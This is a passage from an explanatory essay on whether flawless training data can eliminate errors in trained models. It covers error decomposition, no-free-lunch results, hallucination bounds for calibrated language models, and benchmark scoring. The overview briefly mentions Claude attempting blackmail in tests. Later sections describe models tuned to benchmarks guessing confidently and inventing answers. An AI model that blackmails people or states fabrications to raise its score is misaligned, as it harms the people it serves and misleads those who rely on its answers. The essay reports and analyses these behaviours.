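# Can perfect training data eliminate errors in trained models?

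## What perfect training data means and where errors come from

Machine learning gets a computer to perform a task by giving it examples instead of written rules, and the resulting program is called a model. People often trace a model's mistakes to flaws in its examples, such as wrong answers, gaps, prejudice and material from the worse parts of the internet. The strictest version of this view, that a model trained on flawless data by a sound procedure would make no mistakes, is false in general. So is the nearly opposite view, held by some theorists, that every trained model must err whatever its data. Some narrower claims are true, but identifying them requires a few definitions.

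The simplest counterexample to the claim that a trained model must err is a lookup table, which stores one answer for every possible input. For example, there are 100 possible pairs of single digits to multiply. A program that copies all 100 pairs and their correct products into a list, then answers each question by looking up the pair, will never be wrong. This copying fits the ordinary definition of learning. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) defines a learning algorithm as a mapping from a sample of examples with their answers to a function that answers any input, and copying is such a mapping.

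In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that a program makes no errors if it only repeats passages from an error-free collection of text, or if it always outputs "I don't know". Both programs are useless as models of language, and the researchers prove that models which do fit the language well will make errors even when trained on error-free text.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove a broader result in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. For any list of language models that a computer could enumerate, there is a task on which every model in the list gives at least one wrong answer. The proof numbers the models and the possible input strings, then defines the right answer to string number *i* as something other than the output of model number *i*. Model 1 therefore fails on string 1, model 2 on string 2, and so on. This proof needs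 infinitely many inputs and chooses the right answers based on the models' outputs, whereas single-digit multiplication has only 100 inputs and its answers are fixed in advance. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that language models free of hallucination (plausible false statements) are "mathematically impossible". That conclusion is reasonable for an unlimited range of questions, some of which no program can decide, but it doesn't follow for a finite task. In one of their own proofs, they correct a model that has finitely many errors by using a table of the right answers.

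### Training, memorising and generalising

Most models of interest are neural networks rather than tables. A neural network is a long formula in which layers of multiplication and addition alternate with a simple non-linear step. Its parameters are the formula's adjustable numbers. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual division of parameters into weights and biases.

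Training sets the network's parameters. Each training example pairs an input with a label, the correct answer. The network starts with random parameters and produces an output for each input. A loss function measures the gap between output and label as a single number, and gradient descent, the standard procedure, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers that number. After many repetitions, the outputs on the training examples match the labels closely or exactly.

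A network can match its training data by memorising or by generalising. Memorisation means storing the answers to individual training examples. Generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs that were not in the training data, which usually requires the network to have found a rule that produces them. Researchers tell the two apart by testing the network on data held back from training. A lookup table cannot generalise, but it doesn't need to if it holds every possible input, so memorisation is not in itself a fault.

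### Four meanings of "perfect"

"Perfect data" can mean at least four things, and a good deal of argument about it slides from one to another.

Most people use "perfect training data" to mean that every training example is labeled with the right answer. Cleaning a dataset can at best achieve this, and it does not supply examples that the dataset lacks.

Coverage is the share of a model's future inputs that appear in its training data. It is complete for the 100 products but can never be complete for a system that answers questions in English, because people keep asking new ones.

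Even when every label is correct, the input may not determine the answer. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with identical records, of whom 90 recover. Each record is correctly labeled "recovered" or "not recovered", so further checking can't improve the labels, but nothing in the records distinguishes the patients who recover from those who don't.

Finally, the inputs a model receives in use may differ from its training inputs, which researchers call distribution shift. One cause is that facts go out of date. Mohsin and colleagues count this "temporal decay" among the failures of training data, along with noise and incomplete coverage. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that a system can do well even on held-out test data by relying on superficial features that are dependable only in that dataset. For example, a classifier trained on photographs that show cows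 only in fields may in effect detect grass, and the test will not reveal this because the held-out photographs also show fields.

Coverage and match overlap, but a training set can contain every input and still hold them in the wrong proportions. The proportions don't matter for a lookup table, but they do for a network too small to fit everything. Training such a network favours frequent inputs over rare ones, and inputs that are rare in the training set may be common in use.

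### The decomposition of error

Statisticians sort a model's errors by where they arise. Write R for the average loss of a predictor over the inputs it will meet. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is simply the error rate. Now compare four predictors:

- "best" is the best predictor of any kind, with no limit on its form;
- "family" is the best predictor that any setting of the model's parameters can produce;
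- "fit" is the setting that does best on the training examples;
- "trained" is the setting that training in fact reaches.

The error of the trained model then splits into four parts:

R(trained) = R(best) + [R(family) − R(best)] + [R(fit) − R(family)] + [R(trained) − R(fit)]

As algebra this is trivial, since everything on the right cancels except R(trained). It is useful because each part has its own cause.

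| Part | Name | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| R(best) | Irreducible error, or Bayes error | The input does not determine the answer |
| R(family) − R(best) | Approximation error | No setting of the parameters computes the target exactly |
| R(fit) − R(family) | Estimation error | Finite data leave several answers possible for unseen inputs |
| R(trained) − R(fit) | Optimisation error | Training did not find the best available parameters |

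Bottou and Bousquet added the optimisation term in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, extending an older split into approximation and estimation error. They average each term over the random draw of the training examples. Reducing one term can increase another. A larger family of functions lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error, because more of its members fit the same data. More examples lower estimation error but take longer to process, so with a fixed amount of computing time the optimisation may have to stop early. The optimisation term can even be negative, if stopping early happens to produce a predictor that does better on new inputs than the function in the family that best fits the training examples.

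Jiao and colleagues use a looser form, an inequality. The error above the irreducible level is at most the sum of the approximation error, the optimisation error and twice a "statistical" error. They define the statistical error as the largest gap, across all networks in the family, between average loss on the sample and average loss on the whole population.

For the multiplication table, every part of the error is zero, because each pair has one product, a table can hold any set of products, the examples include all the pairs, and copying is exact. In general, data that are perfect in all four senses remove irreducible error and estimation error. They cannot remove approximation error, which depends on the form of the model, or optimisation error, which depends on the training procedure. Even a "sound procedure" can leave some optimisation error. Gradient descent is sound in the sense that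 it works well in practice, but the guarantees that Jiao and colleagues give for it, with all three errors under control at once, depend on special architectures. The formula does not cover distribution shift, because it assumes that the training examples come from the same source as later inputs.

### When the input does not settle the answer

The hospital records are a clear example of irreducible error. All the inputs are identical, and 90% of them are labeled 1 (recovered). A predictor that always answers 1 is wrong 10% of the time. One that imitates the data by randomly answering 1 in 90% of cases is wrong more often, in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. No predictor whose only input is the record can get below 10%, even if it is trained on a million more such records.

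More informative records would reduce this error. If a blood test separated the patients who recover from those who do not, adding its result to the input would reduce the 10% to zero. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible given this input. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes this precise using conditional entropy, H(Y|X), the average uncertainty about the output Y that remains once a predictor has the input X. It divides the shortfall from perfect reliability into a part that more context could remove, such as a retrieved document or another medical test, and a part that no context could remove because the right answer is a matter of taste. Arithmetic, formal proof and fully specified programming have neither part, so nothing in the task itself rules out a perfect score.

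Deterministic games, like arithmetic, have an irreducible term of zero. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so the position fixes whether the player to move can force a win, can force a draw or must lose against best play. Any errors a chess model makes therefore come from elsewhere. If two moves both win but the label names only one, a scorer who requires that move will wrongly mark the other as an error. Majumdar treats program code the same way. Many different texts satisfy one specification, so correctness is predictable even though the exact text is not.

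### Six correct answers out of eight

Gaps in coverage can produce errors even when irreducible error is zero and every label is correct. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: temperature, colour and smell. Three bits give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible bowls, and a rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each bowl is one of 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. The learner sees six bowls, all correctly labelled "no", but not bowls 110 and 111. Four functions fit this data, because each unseen bowl could be "yes" or "no".

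| Function that still fits | Answer on 110 | Answer on 111 | Share of unseen bowls that the guess "no, no" gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 0 |
| B | no | yes | 1/2 |
| C | yes | no | 1/2 |
| D | yes | yes | 1 |

Averaged over the four functions, the guess is wrong half the time on the two unseen bowls. Every other guess has the same average error, because changing the guess only moves the same four numbers to different rows. Over all eight bowls the average error is one in eight, since a learner can store the six it has seen. This is the smallest instance of the "no free lunch" theorems, under which all learners do equally badly on unseen inputs when averaged equally over every possible function.

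To do better, a learner has to assume something about the target. Suppose it assumes that tastiness depends on at most one of the three features. Functions B, C and D all depend on at least two, so only A fits, and the learner can confidently answer "no, no". If the truth is D (tasty exactly when the first two features are both present), it will be confidently wrong about both bowls, even though all six training labels are correct. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a more general condition, which is that a learner's performance beyond its training set depends on how closely its built-in preferences align with the functions that occur in the world.

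Counting all functions equally is a strong assumption, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that it amounts to assuming learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, explain why learning works so much better in practice than the theorem suggests. Almost every function drawn at random is incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the full list of answers can reproduce it. Real datasets, however, compress well, and neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. The researchers found this bias even in untrained language models with random parameters.

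*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. The researchers trained networks on 64 of these inputs, with correct labels, until the networks made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test half. Ordinary networks did much better when the target function was simple and poorly when it was very complex. The researchers then weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by widening the spread of their initial random parameters, and errors on the simple targets rose markedly. The data and labels stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a model's mistakes on unseen inputs depend on the learner as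 well as on the training data.

### The loss floor of language models

People sometimes cite another number as proof that language models must always make mistakes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, for how this loss falls as models and datasets grow. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

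L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The N term is approximation error, and the D term combines the effects of finite data and unfinished optimisation. As N and D grow without limit, the loss falls towards E, which the researchers estimate at 1.69 and identify with the entropy of natural text. By their fit, E makes up nearly nine-tenths of the loss of Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

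E measures how unpredictable text is, not how many mistakes a model makes, so it does not follow that nine-tenths of Chinchilla's mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose a sentence can continue equally well with "big" or "large", and writers choose each half the time. A perfect model gives each word a probability of one half, and its loss is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, although neither word would be an error. For the hospital records, a predictor that reports a 90% chance of recovery reaches the lowest possible average loss, about 0.33, while the lowest possible error rate is 10%. A model whose average loss is close to the minimum can still make false statements, because a rare fact takes up so few tokens that getting it wrong barely changes the average.

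The floor is also an extrapolation, as nobody has trained an infinite model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and estimated the floor at 1.82 per token, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use an estimate of about 0.32 per byte of recent text, with a range of 0.26 to 0.33. A token usually spans several bytes, so the figures are not directly comparable. The floor also can't be determined from a single model's loss. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) explains that separating a word's inherent unpredictability from the model's own shortfall would require asking people how else the sentence might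 have continued.

### Cases that separate the sources

Eight cases help separate these sources of error. Birthdays in an error-free corpus isolate estimation error, because they follow no rule and the text may mention each one only once or never. A network can only memorise random labels, so they show how much a given number of parameters can store and where approximation error begins. Tic-tac-toe has few enough positions for a researcher to label and check every one, so any errors must come from the network or its training. Addition tests whether a network can learn a rule from a sample of sums when stored answers would fit that sample just as well. A table of collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, compressed into a much smaller network, isolates approximation error. Nim, the Game of Life and chess endgames follow exact rules, and they show optimisation error where training misses a solution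 that the network could represent. Models that answer every training question correctly and behave badly afterwards raise the problem of whether training matches use, because good and bad reasons can lead to the same correct answers. The last case is the blackmail that Claude, Anthropic's language model, attempted in tests, and the claim that text from the internet caused it.

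## Birthdays in an error-free corpus: why a calibrated language model still errs

A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a language model can get one right only by luck or because the date appeared in its training text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

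The researchers' proof gives reason to expect answers like these even from a model trained on error-free text, though wrong dates on the internet could also explain them. They are estimation errors, since each person has only one birthday and some birthdays are missing from the corpus. The proof concerns base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but have not gone through post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves.

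### From writing sentences to judging them

The argument begins with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that gives every error zero probability, so the corpus is error-free. Pretraining produces the base model, which is a second distribution, p̂. The model's error rate, err = p̂(E), is the total probability it gives to errors.

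Kalai and colleagues then set up a yes/no task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from p, so they are all true, and the other half are a uniformly random selection of errors. A classifier has to tell the two apart. Any language model can do this job if it answers "valid" whenever p̂(x), the probability it gives to text x, is above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Here |E| is the number of false texts, so the threshold is the probability that each would get from a model that spread all its probability evenly over them. Write err_iiv for the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong. Then for every base model

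err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of false ones. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays. The last term, δ, measures calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match the frequencies with which things occur. If A is the set of texts to which the model gives more than the threshold probability, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between how often the model's output falls in A and how often real text does.

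Suppose the world contains 1,000 people, every true sentence gives one person's birthday, and writers mention each person equally often. There are then 1,000 true sentences and 364,000 false ones. The training text mentions 800 of the people. A model memorises their birthdays and gives each of those 800 true sentences its correct probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% of the probability evenly over the 200 × 365 = 73,000 sentences it could write about the other 200 people.

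The model gives each of those 73,000 sentences a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore rejects all of them, including the 200 that are true. Those 200 make up 20% of the true half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model puts 80% of its probability above the threshold, and 80% of real text is also above it, so δ is zero. The bound is 20% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because the other 20% of its output is guesses, and 364 of every 365 guesses are wrong.

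The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. A false text above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err. The other mistakes are true texts below the threshold. Let B be the set of all texts there, true or false. Twice the classifier's error on true texts in B equals p(B), the share of real text that falls in B. The model's own share, p̂(B), differs from p(B) by δ. True texts make up at most |V|/|E| of p̂(B), since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. So false texts in B make up at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E| of the model's output. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

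### Why pretraining makes a model calibrated

The bound has force only if δ is small. Pretraining minimises the average of −ln p̂(x) over real text, the loss that the scaling laws track. To see what this does to δ, take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text in A by a number s, and rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to one. The loss changes by

−p(A)·ln s + ln(1 − p̂(A) + s·p̂(A))

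The slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability above the threshold when only 80% of real text falls there. The slope is then 0.1, so making s slightly smaller than 1 reduces the loss. If the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, gradient descent will keep making it until δ is close to zero.

The loss in this derivation is an average over all the text that the source could produce, whereas training uses a sample. A model that only repeats the sample has the lowest loss on that sample. The derivation therefore fits best when training uses most of the text once or a few times, so that each passage works like a fresh draw from the source. A network trained repeatedly on a small corpus can end up with a large δ.

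OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions agree with the theory. The base model's stated probabilities closely matched its success rates, and the match became worse after post-training. This evidence is indirect because calibration on four fixed options differs from calibration over everything a model might write. A small δ is also a weak requirement, since even a model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

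### Counting the facts that appear once

To calculate the bound for birthdays, Kalai and colleagues define a model of arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely possibilities, independently of every other question. The corpus consists of N examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know", which also counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the corpus, divided by N. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and those of two obscure people once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, even though half of the people appear only once.

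Singletons matter because we can use them to estimate how much the corpus is missing. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It says that the probability that the next example will be new is about equal to the share of examples so far that have appeared exactly once. If we remove a random example from the corpus, the rest of the corpus lacks that fact exactly when the example is a singleton. The singleton rate therefore measures how often a fact would have been new to someone who had read everything else.

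The theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the training algorithm:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers per question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 is the number of valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". The third term allows for an unlucky sample. Nothing in training can depend on the birthday of a person the corpus never mentions, so in the proof we can pick that birthday after training. The Is-It-Valid classifier then does no better than chance on that person, no matter how the model distributes its probability. Doubling the classifier's error rate gives roughly the probability of meeting an unmentioned fact, which is sr by Turing's estimate.

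The same theorem has a second half. It describes a calibrated algorithm (δ = 0) that memorises every answer in the corpus and guesses evenly when it has none, and it puts an upper limit on that algorithm's errors. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the two halves give:

| Examples, N | Least possible error for any model, before subtracting δ | Most error for the memorise-and-guess algorithm |
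|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee (the formula is negative) | 24.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The guaranteed error more than doubles between the last two rows only because the allowance for bad luck shrinks, from 11.8 percentage points at a million examples to 1.5 at a hundred million. The singleton rate is the same in every row, and models don't get worse with more data. The figure at one million is low because the proof is loose; the memorise-and-guess algorithm errs at close to 20% in both cases. The researchers' summary, that 20% singletons should lead to errors on at least 20% of birthdays, is an approximation for a very large corpus and a well-calibrated model.

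In practice, a larger corpus would also change the singleton rate, up or down depending on the text. If the text keeps repeating the same people, singletons become rare. But Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that in many natural distributions, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the dataset grows. Public meeting notes, for example, contain many details that nobody repeats.

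That paper proved the first version of the result, for models that write without a prompt and never abstain. It calls facts that appear only once in the training data "monofacts". Its example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of those it writes. In experiments, Miao and Kearns (2026) found that monofacts, calibration and hallucination were related much as the theory predicts.

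### Models that escape the bound

Kalai and colleagues describe four models that never write a falsehood, and all four are consistent with the bound. The table applies the bound to the world of 1,000 people, with "I don't know" added as a valid sentence that never appears in the corpus.

| Model | 2·err_iiv | δ | Guaranteed error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises 800 birthdays and guesses the rest | 20% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
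| Repeats only the 800 training sentences | 20% | 20% | none | 0 |
| Always writes "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | none | 0 |
| Equals the true distribution p | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| States the 800 known birthdays and otherwise abstains | 20% | 20% | none | 0 |

The model that equals p is both calibrated and correct, but its training data would have to include all 1,000 birthdays, and for real language the necessary corpus would be impossibly large. The other three error-free models avoid errors by being miscalibrated. They give zero probability to true sentences about the 200 missing people, so their loss on new text is infinite, and pretraining tends not to produce them.

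The last row resembles the researchers' counterexample to the claim that hallucination is unavoidable. Their proposed system, which anyone could build, looks up a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, in a database, uses a calculator for well-formed sums, and answers everything else with "I don't know". The researchers conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", because the errors follow from the pretraining objective and post-training can use a different one.

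Adding many honest "I don't know" answers to the corpus does not help, because the writers of the corpus abstain when they themselves lack a fact. The theorem already allows for such answers. An obituary writer knows the date of birth and states it. A model that imitates obituaries learns to state dates confidently, even for people whose dates it has never seen.

"Calibrated" has two senses in this debate. In the first, a model is calibrated if it has a low δ, meaning that its output falls above the threshold about as often as real text does. In the second, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, a model accurately estimates how likely its own answer is to be correct. An assistant needs behavioural calibration to abstain at the right moments, and it is consistent to want this in a model with a high δ.

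### Why the guesses survive post-training

DeepSeek-V3 still invented birthdays after post-training. The researchers blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model tuned to score well should always guess. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

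Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in the journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made more than three times as many false statements. When the researchers told both models that abstaining would earn no points, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy was slightly higher than o4-mini's, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

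Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t), then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. When the penalty is stated, the same model can guess in an exam and say "I don't know" elsewhere.

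In February 2026 the researchers tested how such scoring would affect a developer's choices. They took four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced every model's accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer looking at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one point per mistake, it raised every model's score (GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30). The scoring rule can therefore change whether a safeguard appears to help, but the experiment did not test whether training under the new rule would produce more honest models.

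A model that abstains to avoid errors can also withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has well-calibrated confidence. To reduce errors to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers, or 39 of the 75 it would have given per hundred questions. This happens because confidence can be accurate on average and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that reports 75% confidence on every question and is right three times in four is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify which quarter of its answers to withhold.

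*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) raises a different objection, that calibration and abstention cannot correct a model's mistaken internal picture of the world. They can suppress false output, but they do not make the model better at the task. This does not undermine the theorem, which concerns only false statements and not usefulness. It is a stronger objection to the remedy, since a model with a wrong picture may be confident in its wrong answers and therefore not abstain. The 2026 experiment contains some evidence of this. With penalties of 3 and 9 points stated in the question, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

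### Stronger claims of inevitability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli reached a harsher conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), using computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. One argument, the diagonal construction, defines a task so that its right answers differ from the models' outputs. Another uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues set out the proof that any model that answers this question with yes or no must be wrong for infinitely many programs. If it were wrong for only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would turn it into a program that solves the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists.

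These theorems are correct and apply to all models, calibrated or not. They conflict with the database-and-calculator example only because the two rely on different definitions of hallucination. In the halting proof, the model may answer only yes or no. If it could also abstain, an error-free program would be easy to write. It would run the given program for a million steps, answer "it stops" if the program has stopped, and otherwise answer "I don't know". In the diagonal proof, any output other than the right answer counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The theorems establish that no model can answer every question correctly. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and say in OpenAI's summary of their work that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer.

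The computability results also give no error rate. A model may fail on infinitely many inputs that are together so rare that no user ever encounters one, a point Suzuki and colleagues make in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. The singleton bound covers a narrower class of models and questions, but it predicts how often errors will occur on ordinary facts, so it is more informative about why chatbots invent birthdays.

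### Validity against breadth

In a separate line of theory, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study whether a learner that sees only correct examples can ever stop making mistakes. In their setting, called language generation in the limit, a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each string, the learner must produce a new one. It succeeds if, after some finite time, everything it produces belongs to the secret language.

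Suppose each language consists of the multiples of some whole number, and the first string revealed from an unknown language is 12. The language's number must divide 12, so a learner that produces only multiples of 12 will never be wrong, even though it never finds out which language it is dealing with. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can eventually stop making mistakes for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising, because identifying the language from correct examples alone is impossible for many such collections. However, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and the learner may not be able to tell when its mistakes have ended.

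If the secret language is the even numbers, the cautious learner's multiples of 12 make up only a sixth of it. In this easy collection, a better learner can eventually cover the whole language by using the greatest common divisor of everything revealed so far. But Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) proved that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The second failure is called mode collapse.

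Kleinberg and Wei have since shown how much of a language an algorithm can cover while eventually producing only valid strings. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) recounts that the original algorithm could end up covering a vanishing fraction of the language. A newer one covers at least half of it, in the limit, for every countable collection. Half is the best possible guarantee, because the learner may not repeat strings that the adversary has revealed, and these can make up the other half. Requiring validity therefore does reduce breadth, but by less than the phrase "mode collapse" suggests.

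Panigrahi and colleagues relax the rules by letting the learner keep making mistakes for ever, at a limited rate. This makes a difference only for uncountable collections, which are too large to number. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection that a learner can handle at that error rate but no lower. They also construct a collection for which, whatever algorithm the learner uses, the adversary can prevent it from ever producing a correct new string.

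Countability explains why the positive theorem and the birthday theorem can both be true. An endless list of people with arbitrary birthdays has uncountably many possible versions, so the guarantee of eventual correctness does not cover it. The guarantee does hold for languages that a computer program can define, because there are only countably many of them. Unlimited correct examples can therefore eventually eliminate errors when the examples follow a rule, provided the learner has enough time and can lose some breadth.

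### Output beyond the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements that were not in its training data. Calibration together with a substantial share of unseen facts implies innovation. Innovation in turn implies hallucination with high probability, and hallucination always implies innovation, because every statement in an error-free corpus is true. To avoid hallucinating, a model therefore has to stop making statements that were not in its training data, whether or not it is calibrated.

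The link from innovation to hallucination depends on Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. Suppose one unseen statement in 365 is true. A model that assigns 5% of its probability to unseen statements then has an expected error rate of 5% × 364/365, or just under 5%, however it divides that 5% among them. More data can reduce the number of unseen facts, but it does not improve guesses about those that remain. One earlier bound became vacuous for a large enough corpus, which left open the possibility that more data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava remove the dependence on corpus size and so rule out this possibility for any model that continues to innovate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) applies the singleton bound to scientific discovery, where the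 aim is to produce statements beyond the training data.

The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but false for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can correctly compute a sum that nobody has ever written down. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts like these, or on facts that its training text repeats.

### Errors on facts that the text repeats

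Models still make mistakes where the singleton bound predicts none. They rarely get a country's capital wrong, as expected for facts that appear many times. But titles of books and articles also appear many times, on authors' web pages, in publishers' catalogues and in other works' references, and invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Some models also miscount letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK".

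Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models, which either cannot represent the right answer or can but fit it badly. Their clearest case of the first kind is the trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two words before it. In the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", the two words before "her" and "his" are "out of". The model therefore has the same input in both cases and must be wrong at least half the time, however much flawless text it was trained on.

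Counting letters is a milder case. Language models receive text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, that hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. On invented references, the researchers observe that a neural network stores information less reliably than a database filled from the same training text. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) goes further and derives hallucination from the best possible use of limited memory.

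## Random labels: how much a network can memorise exactly

Limited memory causes errors only when it is too small to hold the facts, so it matters how much a network can store exactly. Three claims need separate evidence: that some setting of a network's parameters reproduces a given finite table, that training will find such a setting, and that the stored table helps on inputs outside it.

### Fifty thousand random labels

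In the best-known experiment on exact storage, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*) replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a class chosen at random. The labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could learn them, but because they followed no rule, it had to memorise them image by image. The researchers did not adjust the training settings to make this easier.

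| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

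Two of the four networks made no mistakes on the 50,000 training images, and the other two got about 90 and 330 wrong. On new images, all four did about as well as random guessing, which is the best possible result with random labels. Training took longer than with the true labels, by only a small constant factor. The networks could also fit random labels when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels. They began to fit the random pixels sooner than the photographs, possibly because noise images differ from one another more than photographs of similar objects do.

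The networks could reproduce random labels, which contain no pattern to make the task easier, so errors on the training set are not an inherent feature of neural networks. These networks had ample capacity, though, with between 24 and 35 parameters for each image.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives a different reason why the result surprised theorists. In the classical account, a model does well on new data because its family of functions is too simple to fit noise, so it should have a high training error on random labels. But Inception fitted random labels perfectly, and when trained on true labels, the same network classified 86% of new images correctly. The size of the family can't explain the difference, since it was the same in both cases. A preference for simple functions, like the one Mingard and colleagues weakened in their experiment, is a more promising explanation.

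### Enough weights for any n examples

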